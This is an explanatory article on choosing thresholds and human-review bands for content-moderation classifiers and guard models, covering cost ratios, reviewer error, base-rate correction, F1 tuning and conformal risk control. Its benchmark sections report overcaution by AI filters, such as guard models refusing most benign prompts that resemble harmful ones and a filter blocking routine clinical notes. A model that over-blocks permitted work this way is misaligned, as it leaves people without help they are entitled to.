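A review band based only on probabilities can miss messages that differ greatly from anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls such items novel and distinguishes them from ambiguous ones. For example, a threat in a new code might get a tail probability of 0.01 and pass without review. To catch such messages, the operator needs a separate check for unfamiliar content, which can run before the classifier.

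Some decisions also depend on chance differences in the training data. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 versions of a model on different samples of the same data about criminal defendants. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the versions were split almost evenly on whether the person would reoffend. Each version gave a definite answer, so the disagreement was visible only when the researchers compared them. The researchers suggest that the system should decline to decide such cases. Similarly, an operator could retrain a filter several times and send reviewers the messages whose decisions keep changing.

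### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers are not always right. Let m be the share of content at or above the cutoff that reviewers wrongly allow, and w the share of content below the cutoff that they wrongly block. The expected cost of a review is then

r + p × m × C_under + (1 − p) × w × C_over

Setting this equal to the cost of allowing and then to the cost of blocking gives new limits for the band:

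lower limit = (r + w × C_over) / ((1 − m) × C_under + w × C_over)

upper limit = ((1 − w) × C_over − r) / ((1 − w) × C_over + m × C_under)

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds of this kind for an imperfect medical test. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The table applies the formulas to error costs of 1 and 4 and a review cost of 0.2:

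| Reviewers' error rate (m and w) | Review band |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| 40% | None |

As reviewers make more errors, the upper limit of the range of scores sent to review falls much faster than the lower limit rises. A message at 0.7 is probably harmful, and a reviewer might mistakenly allow it, which costs four times as much as a wrong block. A reviewer error rate of 10% is enough to make blocking the message outright the better choice.

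Operators should measure reviewers' error rates on messages inside the band. Reviewers may be nearly perfect on ordinary traffic, most of which is obviously harmless, and much worse on the ambiguous messages that the filter sends them.

Review can also increase the expected cost when people disagree about the standard. Suppose 40% of users would place a message at or above the cutoff, and the cost of each action depends on how many users would disagree with it. Allowing the message costs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and blocking it costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A reviewer chosen at random from the same population would block it 40% of the time, so sending it to review costs 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.4, including 0.2 for the review itself. This is more than twice the cost of blocking it without review. Such messages need a policy decision that reviewers can apply consistently.

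### When there are too few reviewers

The band may contain far more messages than people can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

If the number of reviews is fixed, the operator should rank messages by the expected cost of their lowest-cost automatic action and review the highest-ranked first. Franc and colleagues prove that this order is best when every review has the same cost. With error costs of 1 and 4, a message at 0.25 comes before one at 0.50, because their expected costs are 0.75 and 0.50. Limiting reviews this way has the same effect as raising r until the queue is short enough. If reviewers have time only for messages with an expected cost above 0.6, the band narrows to between 0.15 and 0.40.

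Messages that don't get reviewed should go back to the ordinary threshold rather than being blocked whenever the classifier is uncertain. At a tail probability of 0.1, the expected cost is 0.9 for blocking and 0.4 for allowing.

A limit on reviews can also change which classifier is best. Shifman Abukasis and colleagues imagine a hospital with 1,000 possible COVID-19 patients, 100 of whom are infected. Missing an infected person costs $19 and flagging a healthy one costs $1.

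| | People flagged | Infected people among them | Total cost | Total cost if the hospital can flag at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 80 | $500 | $1,200 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | $780 | $780 |

Model A has the lower cost when the hospital can select any number of people. But it gives all 200 people the same probability of infection, so a hospital that can select only 100 would have to choose them at random and would expect to find only 40 infected people. An operator with few reviewers should similarly compare classifiers on the messages each would put at the front of the queue.

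Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with fixed review bands. The first is that a band based on average harm can select the wrong posts. Suppose removing a type A post always prevents 1 unit of harm. Its average harm is close to zero, so it looks borderline, but a reviewer would only confirm that it should be removed. Type B posts have a 90% chance of providing 10 units of benefit to users and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. They are worth keeping on average, but a reviewer who found the harmful ones would prevent an average of 2 units of harm per post reviewed, so reviewers' time is better spent on type B.

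Traffic and staffing also change from hour to hour, so a fixed band overloads reviewers at busy times and leaves them idle at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only when the expected benefit of review outweighs the delay it would cause for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The band then narrows as the queue grows. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

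Reviewing only uncertain posts also leaves gaps in the data. If the filter wrongly gives a type of post a very low probability of harm, reviewers never see posts of that type and the error persists. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve a place in the review queue for posts that are useful mainly for training the classifier.

### What wrong probabilities do to these rules

All these rules depend on accurate probabilities. Suppose a classifier's tail probabilities are twice as high as they should be. The upper limit of the review band, 0.80, then means a true probability of 0.40. The filter blocks messages just above 0.80 without review, even though 60% of them belong below the cutoff.

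The rule with a cost for every level is even more sensitive because it gives heavy weight to rare severe harm. Under the example's costs, the insult from earlier, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.01, has an expected cost of 2.15 if allowed and 2.00 if blocked, so the filter should block it. If the true chance of "high" is 0.5% instead of 1%, with the difference going to "low", the expected costs are about 1.66 and 2.01, and the filter should allow it. Few operators have enough examples of severe content to tell 0.5% from 1%, so they should check whether a decision depends on such a small difference before relying on it.

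A change in the base rate causes a predictable kind of error. Suppose a classifier is accurate on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, and the operator uses it on traffic in which only 2% are. Elkan derives a correction, which assumes that harmful messages look the same in both places and so do harmless ones. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (new odds of harm overall / old odds of harm overall)

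The overall odds of harm fall from 1 to 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A score of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, so the corrected odds are 0.0051 and the true probability of harm is about 0.5%. A filter with an uncorrected threshold of 0.2 would therefore make nearly 200 wrong blocks for every correct one among items that score exactly 0.2. To block items with a true probability of at least 0.2, the operator would have to set the threshold on the uncorrected score at about 0.92.

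Some developers build the costs into the training data by leaving out some of the harmless examples. For costs of 1 and 4, they would keep a quarter of the harmless examples and then use a threshold of 0.5. If an operator unaware of this applied a threshold of 0.2 to the resulting scores, they would be counting the costs twice, and the filter would start blocking at a true probability of about 6%. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, which also lets the operator change the costs without retraining.

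Uncalibrated scores often lead to bad thresholds. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score instead of text on six datasets, four of which covered moderation and safety. They aimed to limit the share of harmful items among those the system allows, rather than to minimize cost. If the limit is 5%, the simplest method is to block everything with a score of at least 0.05. With calibrated scores this would be cautious, because every allowed item would have less than a 5% chance of being harmful. But simple ways to choose a threshold exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for a method that tests candidate thresholds statistically on labelled data.

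A poorly calibrated classifier can still be useful. On a dataset of attempts to hijack a model's instructions, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error of 47%, but it scored a random harmful item above a random harmless one about 97% of the time. The two-cost rule needs only one threshold, so an operator could keep this model's ranking and use labelled examples to find a better threshold. The rule with a cost for every level is harder to fix because it adds up several tail probabilities. If each is wrong by a different amount, the sum can put messages in the wrong order. Changing the cutoff wouldn't correct that order, so the operator has to correct each tail probability separately before setting one.

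Review doesn't solve the problem, because the filter uses the same probabilities to decide which messages to send to reviewers. An overconfident classifier keeps messages out of the review band, so its errors go unreviewed. A classifier with weak confidence signals can send too many messages to review. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a fixed break-even rule for passing support tickets to people. In seven of the setups with prompted language models, the rule sent every ticket to people, which prevented automatic errors but left them with all the work.

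## Where the costs come from

Severity levels only rank content, so they can't supply the costs in the threshold rule. Ranking high above medium doesn't show whether missing one high-severity message is as bad as missing two medium ones or fifty, or how either miss compares with blocking a harmless message. Operators can estimate these costs by asking people about trade-offs, using surveys, or working backwards from thresholds already in use.

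### Asking about trade-offs

The simplest question to ask is how many harmless messages someone would block to stop one harmful message. An answer of 4 means under-blocking is four times as bad as over-blocking, which gives a threshold of 0.2. Operators should ask separately about each severity level and show real examples.

People may find it easier to choose between two sets of results than to state costs directly. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) describes a method in which people compare tables of correct and incorrect decisions, and software infers from their choices how costly they consider each kind of error. Suppose filter A misses 20 harmful messages and blocks 100 harmless ones, while filter B misses 10 and blocks 160. Someone who prefers B accepts 60 more wrong blocks to avoid 10 misses, so they consider a miss at least 6 times as costly as a wrong block.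 If they also prefer B to filter C, which misses 5 and wrongly blocks 210, they consider a miss at most 10 times as costly. Together, these choices put the threshold between 0.09 and 0.14.

In interviews for *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a thesis on the method, participants said they struggled to choose when the options differed in both misses and false positives. Most said they preferred the option with fewer misses, although one stopped preferring it when the number of false positives became very large. If someone always picks the fewest misses, no finite cost for a miss fits their answers, and a filter built on those answers would block everything. The interviewer should therefore keep raising the number of false positives in the option with fewer misses until the person switches to the other one.

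The answers also depend on whom the operator asks. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out that a clinician and a patient may put different costs on the same diagnostic error. Evaluators usually avoid the problem by choosing measures that treat both errors as equally costly, but that is also a decision about costs. At a moderation company, staff who handle appeals from blocked users may put a higher cost on over-blocking than staff who handle abuse reports do.

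### Surveys of perceived severity

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each participant saw a random half of the types. For each one, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and they could enter any amount. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

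Among Americans, the average money-based severity score was almost 15 times as high for child exploitation imagery as for clickbait and similar content, but the average score on the five-point scale was only 1.88 times as high. In all eight countries, the money-based scores rose roughly exponentially from the mildest type of content to the worst, so the gaps between types grew with severity. This is a good reason not to assume that every step up a harm scale adds the same cost.

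But the figure of 15 can't be used as a ratio of costs, because the researchers rescaled each person's answers to compare people and currencies. Each person's lowest answer became 0 and their highest became 550,000, so someone who would fine $100 for the mildest content and $200 for the worst gets the same two scores as someone who would fine $1 and $1 million. If everyone had given clickbait their lowest amount, its average would have been 0 and the ratio infinite.

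The countries also ranked the harms differently. Correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and depictions of self-injury ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. Countries agreed most about the mildest and worst types of content, so a single set of costs is hardest to justify in the middle of the scale.

The survey had no question about how bad it is to remove a harmless post, so an operator would still need to ask people how they weigh that error against missing a harmful one. Suppose people consider missing a medium message as bad as five wrong blocks, and better survey data show that high content is ten times as bad as medium. Missing a high message would then be as bad as 50 wrong blocks, and the threshold would be 0.17 for medium and 0.02 for high.

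### Working backwards from a threshold

An operator can also calculate the cost ratio that an existing threshold t implies:

cost ratio = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.9 implies that over-blocking is nine times as bad as under-blocking. An operator who uses that threshold but considers a missed threat worse than a blocked joke should change either the threshold or that judgment.

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If only 60% of the messages scored 0.9 are harmful, the threshold implies that over-blocking is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as costly as under-blocking. Labeling a sample of messages that the filter only just blocked is safer. If 30% of them belong at or above the level cutoff, the threshold implies that under-blocking is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as costly as over-blocking. This check also works for services that return only a severity level and hide the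 threshold. The result doesn't show what anyone intended, since the threshold may be a default that nobody chose for its consequences.

### How precise the costs need to be

Rough cost estimates are often enough. If everyone agrees that under-blocking is between 2 and 10 times as costly as over-blocking, the threshold must be between 0.09 and 0.33. They can all agree to block messages that score above this range and allow those that score below it. If 180 of 10,000 messages fall inside the range, the disagreement affects less than 2% of traffic.

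To choose a threshold inside the band, the operator can use the midpoint of the two costs, which is 6 and gives a threshold of 1/7, or 0.14. This choice minimizes the largest avoidable cost on any one message, measured in wrong blocks:

| True cost of under-blocking | Worst mistake at a threshold of 0.14 | Cost of that decision | Cost of the better decision | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
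| 2 | Blocking a message at 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 10 | Allowing a message just below 0.14 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.33, the avoidable cost could reach 2.67.

Rough cost estimates are less helpful for the most severe content. If a miss could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times as costly as a wrong block, the band of possible cutoffs runs from 0.09 down to 0.001, and a large share of harmless traffic may fall inside it. An overconfident classifier can also make the band look emptier than it should, because it gives few messages a probability in that range.

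### How often guard models make each error

In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared guard models on 7,232 prompts from three test sets. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and had several models in the comparison, but Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. One test set, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests. Some models caught more unsafe prompts than others but also blocked more safe ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* concludes that no guard model is best for every product. Its headline ranking uses the F1 score, which doesn't show which error a model tends to make, so operators should look at the separate figures for each error.

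*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among 18 guard models. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mostly over-blocked, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly under-blocked. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocking 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, if 2% of prompts were unsafe, about five of every six blocks would be wrong. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the measured errors may be disagreements between models.

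Over-blocking rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged about 0.06% of ordinary requests, such as maths and programming problems. *Membrane* (2026) used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and the guard models WildGuard and GuardReasoner refused about three quarters of them. Llama Guard 3 refused the fewest of these prompts, but it also blocked the fewest plainly harmful prompts in XSTest. A filter with a very low average over-blocking rate can still block many harmless requests from people who often discuss dangerous subjects for good reasons.

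Müller (2025) describes such a case in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. Müller's company was developing a transcription tool for psychologists and psychiatrists, and Azure's filter blocked routine notes such as "no self-injury intentions". Müller had already relaxed the filter as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exemption. A Microsoft moderator replied that Microsoft deliberately makes the filters conservative about self-harm, and that they can't reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a real intention. The moderator added that Microsoft can grant exemptions for tightly controlled clinical uses.

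One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a product's industry is a poor guide to how much harm a block causes or prevents. Artificial Analysis recommends strict filters for clinical tools, but in Müller's product a block stops a clinician from keeping a required record. It also prevents little harm, because the clinician has already heard what the patient said. A chatbot that gives advice to patients might need a much stricter filter.

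Under-blocking harms different people. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people, of whom 83% had seen self-harm content on social media without searching for it. About 86% were 14 or younger when they first saw any. Roughly three quarters of those with a history of self-harm said such content had led them to harm themselves more severely. Nearly everyone in the survey had such a history, so the figures don't describe social media users in general, and people can misjudge what caused their behaviour. But the survey suggests that missed content can seriously harm a vulnerable minority even if most viewers are unharmed.

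### Meta's change of threshold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deliberately accepted more under-blocking in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. They would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would wait for user reports before acting on milder ones. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him as saying that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

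Under the two-cost rule, this means Meta put a higher relative cost on over-blocking. Raising a threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, would increase the cost ratio from 4 to 9. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that the company raised its thresholds but doesn't give the numbers, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio.

The same report estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and says that Meta halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. The number of mistakes can fall because a company removes less, so precision is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a global precision of more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement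 Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. If these figures are comparable with the December 2024 estimate, precision has improved by one to twelve percentage points. A precision of about 90% doesn't imply a threshold of about 0.9, because precision is an average over all removals and the least certain ones are wrong more often.

Meta doesn't report how much harmful content its filters miss. The closest measure is prevalence, its estimate of how much of the content people view breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed stable for most types of content, but for violent and graphic content on Facebook it changed considerably:

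| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training that affected labels |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

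Meta says its effort to reduce mistakes contributed to the first rise. We can't tell from the later figures how much the higher thresholds mattered, because the labelling changed too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which may make comparisons even harder.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before Meta reduced content moderation to 78,000 in the six months after, and violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence,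 hate speech jumped fourfold*. The shares therefore rose less sharply, from about 1.1% to 1.4% for abusive comments and from about 0.08% to 0.14% for violent threats.

The study can't isolate the effect of the thresholds, since Meta had also started recommending more political content. Language models classified the comments, with a reported accuracy of about 79%. Meta told AFP, whose report appears in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. Meta's statement and the study's findings could both be true, because abuse of 100 politicians can triple without noticeably changing the platform-wide average. The politicians also had to deal with the total number of threats, which rose much faster than the share.

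Other critics focused on how Meta made the decision. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says Meta announced the changes "hastily" and published nothing about whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked the company to assess whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries with armed conflict. In NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*, the researcher Yaël Eisenstat says outsiders can't know how much dangerous content platforms act on because the platforms have too little incentive to be transparent.

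A better classifier can reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company's newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. Costs determine the best threshold for a given classifier, but improving the classifier may help more than moving the threshold.

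### How to weigh the two errors

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to weigh the errors. This table shows a hypothetical filter applied to 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. In the last column, a miss counts four times as much as a wrong block.

| Threshold | Harmful messages allowed | Harmless messages blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 130 | 5 | 525 |
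| 0.50 | 70 | 40 | 320 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 130 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 310 | 390 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 800 | 832 |

A threshold of 0.20 minimizes the total expected cost, but the total doesn't show who bears the errors. All 130 wrong blocks might affect speakers of one dialect, or most of the 40 missed messages might target the same few people. Supporters of this approach can answer that the operator should assign higher costs to errors that repeatedly hurt the same group. They can also point out that every threshold implies some costs, so it is better to state them.

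The Neyman-Pearson approach instead limits the rate of one type of error and minimizes the other. A company and a regulator may find it easier to agree on "miss no more than 5%" than on the cost of missing a threat. But the result depends on which error they limit. Allowing at most 5% of harmful messages through requires the 0.01 threshold, which blocks 800 harmless messages. Blocking at most 0.5% of harmless messages requires the 0.50 threshold, which misses 70 harmful ones. Meeting a limit can also greatly increase the other error. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 catches 12 more harmful messages but blocks 490 more harmless ones, or about 41 for each additional harmful message caught. The operator can relax the limit if this ratio seems unreasonable, but costs are then influencing the decision.

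Others put precaution first. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), who tested 14 guard models in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, call recall the critical metric because they consider missed harm the greater risk. Their argument is most convincing for irreversible harm, such as an attack that kills many people. But taken alone, it gives no reason not to block everything, which would achieve perfect recall. It is more defensible to set very low thresholds only for a few narrowly defined harms and give people a quick way to appeal. Researchers and clinicians who work on those subjects would still face most of the wrong blocks.

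People who prioritize expression and access would choose a threshold nearer 0.90. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's recognition that automated moderation makes many mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen restrictions evenly, not only for controversial American political topics. The strongest objection is that threats also silence people. Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that rules against intimidation protect speech, as Security Management recounts. Defenders of the higher threshold can reply that protecting speech doesn't require tolerating incitement. The Oversight Board requires strong justification for restricting speech, yet it unanimously ordered Meta to remove three posts that advocated violence during the 2024 riots in the UK. Even so, this approach harms people targeted by abuse that falls short of incitement.

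Operators and users could also choose for themselves, since they often know their needs better than the company that built the filter. But the person choosing may not be the one who suffers from the errors. Someone who sends threats would choose a lenient filter, and a business may prefer whichever error produces fewer complaints. A reasonable compromise is to allow free choice where the effects fall mainly on the person choosing, and to set a fixed minimum where they fall on children or other third parties. Müller's clinicians could then turn off the self-harm filter for their own notes, but not for messages that the software sends to patients.

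## Setting a cutoff from limited labelled data

An operator can derive a probability threshold from how bad each of the two errors is, but many filters return scores that aren't reliable probabilities. For those filters, the operator has to find a cutoff by running them on labelled examples, and severe examples are usually scarce.

Ding and colleagues used a language model to help label FlexBench, the test set of 4,000 prompts and responses they released in February 2026. The model proposed a severity level for each item, then five annotators corrected the proposals and checked each other's work. This raised output from about 25 items per annotator-hour to 90, but people who see a suggested level first may accept it too readily.

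As mentioned earlier, Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts fell 19.2%, from 83.0 under the strict policy (block from low upward) to 67.1 under the loose one (block only high and extreme). It fell even though the researchers had tuned each threshold on a validation set of 400 other items. The model's built-in strict and loose modes score almost the same, at 82.6 and 66.7. The lower base rate under the loose policy can't easily explain the whole drop, because the researchers' own model, FlexGuard, lost only 6.8% on the same prompts.

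### How FlexGuard learned its score

FlexGuard rates content from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each of the five levels. Most public training data have only safe/unsafe labels, so the researchers had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score the training examples using a written rubric. They chose it over GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 because it agreed with people most often on a sample of 1,000 items.

They then adjusted each score to fit the example's existing label:

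- labelled safe: new score = 0.4 × old score
- labelled unsafe: new score = 40 + 0.6 × old score

A score of 50 therefore becomes 20 if the example was labelled safe and 70 if it was labelled unsafe. The adjustment slightly improved agreement with people, but it can move content up a level. Here, the unsafe label moves the example from the moderate range to the high range.

The model first learned to imitate Doubao's reasoning and the adjusted scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right category of harm and for giving a score close to the target. Without the reward for the score, the average F1 on prompts fell from 81.8 to 69.7.

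### Fixed and tuned cutoffs

Ding and colleagues chose FlexGuard's cutoffs in two ways. The fixed cutoffs come from the rubric and are 20 for the strict policy, 40 for the moderate and 60 for the loose. For the tuned cutoffs, they tried values from 0 to 100 on the validation set and kept the one with the highest F1 score. The table compares FlexGuard under both kinds of cutoff with the tuned versions of two guard models and with two general-purpose models that had the policy in their prompts.

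| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, fixed | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard, tuned | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
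| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

Tuned cutoffs did better on average, by about 1.5 points on both prompts and responses. Fixed cutoffs did better under the moderate policy, but only by about half a point. The largest gap, 5.4 points, was on responses under the loose policy. The score adjustment may be responsible, because it pushed some moderate content above the fixed cutoff of 60.

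FlexGuard had a higher average than every competitor even with fixed cutoffs, so an operator with no labelled data could reasonably start with those cutoffs. The paper's text gives its lead over GPT-5 on responses as 9.64%, but the scores in the paper's table give 3.7%.

The test may also favour FlexGuard. The paper doesn't name the model that proposed the test labels, but that model's reported agreement with people (69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses) is identical to Doubao-1.6-Pro's. If it was the same model, FlexGuard learned its scores from the model that proposed the test labels. On public test sets with their own labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and just behind BingoGuard. It still had the highest average on responses, at 88.3.

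Some of the competitors' tuned scores look wrong. On responses under the moderate policy, WildGuard scored 77.54 without tuning but 54.55 with it, which is exactly what a filter would get by blocking everything. A search for the highest F1 score should have kept the original threshold, so a fault in the tuning seems more likely than bad luck. Llama Guard 3 also got the score for blocking everything, 66.67, on prompts under the strict policy, though this was an improvement on its untuned score of 48.28.

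### What tuning for F1 assumes

Blocking everything can improve the F1 score because of how the score treats each additional block:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct blocks, FP the number of wrong blocks and FN the number of misses. Blocking one more message always adds 1 to the denominator, because a harmless message adds 1 to FP, while a harmful one adds 2 to 2TP and subtracts 1 from FN. A harmful message also adds 2 to the numerator, so blocking a message that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p on average. The block therefore raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1 score.

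Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 score the classifier can achieve. This threshold therefore depends on how well the classifier works on that data. Unlike the threshold from the cost-based rule, it doesn't depend on how much harm a miss does. The last column of this table shows the costs each threshold implies.

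| Best achievable F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9.0 |

If an operator replaced a good classifier with a poor one and tuned for F1 again, the new threshold would give misses more weight than before, even though the harm was the same. A threshold tuned for F1 also can't exceed 0.5, so it never suits an operator who considers wrong blocks worse than misses.

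A classifier that can't tell any two messages apart gets its best F1 score by blocking everything. Lipton and colleagues found a real example in software that tagged biomedical articles with 26,853 possible terms. When they chose thresholds to maximize the average F1 score across terms, the software assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. An operator who tunes a separate cutoff for each category of harm could have the same problem with a rare category.

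Tuning for F1 doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that the scores only need to rank messages by their probability of harm. An operator can also search for the lowest total cost without probabilities, by counting the misses and wrong blocks at each cutoff and multiplying them by their costs. The hypothetical filter in the previous section had its lowest total cost at a threshold of 0.20, but its F1 score is highest at 0.50, where it is 0.70. If a miss cost 20 times as much as a wrong block instead of four times, the lowest-cost threshold would be 0.05, but the best threshold for F1 would still be 0.50.

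### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful, as in FlexBench under the strict policy, and it gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, Elkan's correction from earlier lowers the odds from 9 to 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 0.091, a probability of about 0.08. About 11 of every 12 such messages would be harmless.

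With several levels, the operator can multiply each level's probability by that level's share of live traffic, divide by its share of the test set, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented message, with FlexBench's shares and invented shares for live traffic:

| | Benign | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme | Moderate or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test set | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
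| Share of live traffic | 97% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Original probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Corrected probability | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The correction requires content at each level to look the same in the test set as in live traffic. FlexBench probably doesn't meet this condition, because some of its benign items are XSTest's safe prompts, which contain unsafe-sounding words. Ordinary harmless messages are easier to recognize and seldom score 0.9. If the test set has too many difficult harmless items, the true probability will be higher than 0.08. If harmful messages in live traffic are better disguised than those in the test set, fewer of them will score 0.9 and the true probability will be lower.

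FlexGuard's score isn't a probability, so an operator can't correct it this way. They can instead weight the validation items when they count errors. If 1% of messages in the traffic are harmful but half the validation items are, each harmless item has to count 99 times as much as each harmful one, so wrongly blocking a single harmless item can move the cutoff a long way.

### Sampling error

A cutoff is an estimate, and small samples make it imprecise. If FlexBench's 400 validation items have the same mix as its test set, about 50 of the prompts are high or extreme. If a filter catches 40 of those 50, its recall is 80% in the sample, but the true recall could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

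The rate of wrong blocks is also hard to estimate. If a filter blocks none of 200 harmless messages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly block nearly 150 messages in a stream of 10,000, 100 of them harmful.

Choosing the best of many cutoffs adds a bias, because the best result in a sample is partly luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that it is especially bad for F1 when harm is rare. If the scores carry no information and 1% of messages are harmful, the best cutoff for F1 blocks everything. But if the top-scoring message happens to be harmful, a cutoff that blocks only that message will have a higher F1 in any sample of fewer than about 9,900 messages.

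Operators should measure the chosen cutoff's error rates on labelled items they didn't use to choose it. They can also draw many random samples from the validation set, with replacement, and choose a cutoff from each. If these cutoffs range from 35 to 65 on FlexGuard's scale, the validation set is too small to improve much on a fixed cutoff of 40 or 60.

### Conformal risk control

Some operators would rather limit the share of severe content they miss than minimize a total cost. Conformal risk control lets them do this with a guarantee that holds even for small samples and badly calibrated scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to limit how often a model's predictions are wrong. Applied to a filter, it has four steps:

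1. Collect n severe messages, meaning messages whose true level is at or above the level cutoff. These are the calibration messages.
2. Score them with the filter.
3. Choose a limit on the chance of missing a new severe message, such as 5%.
4. Use the highest score cutoff for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the limit.

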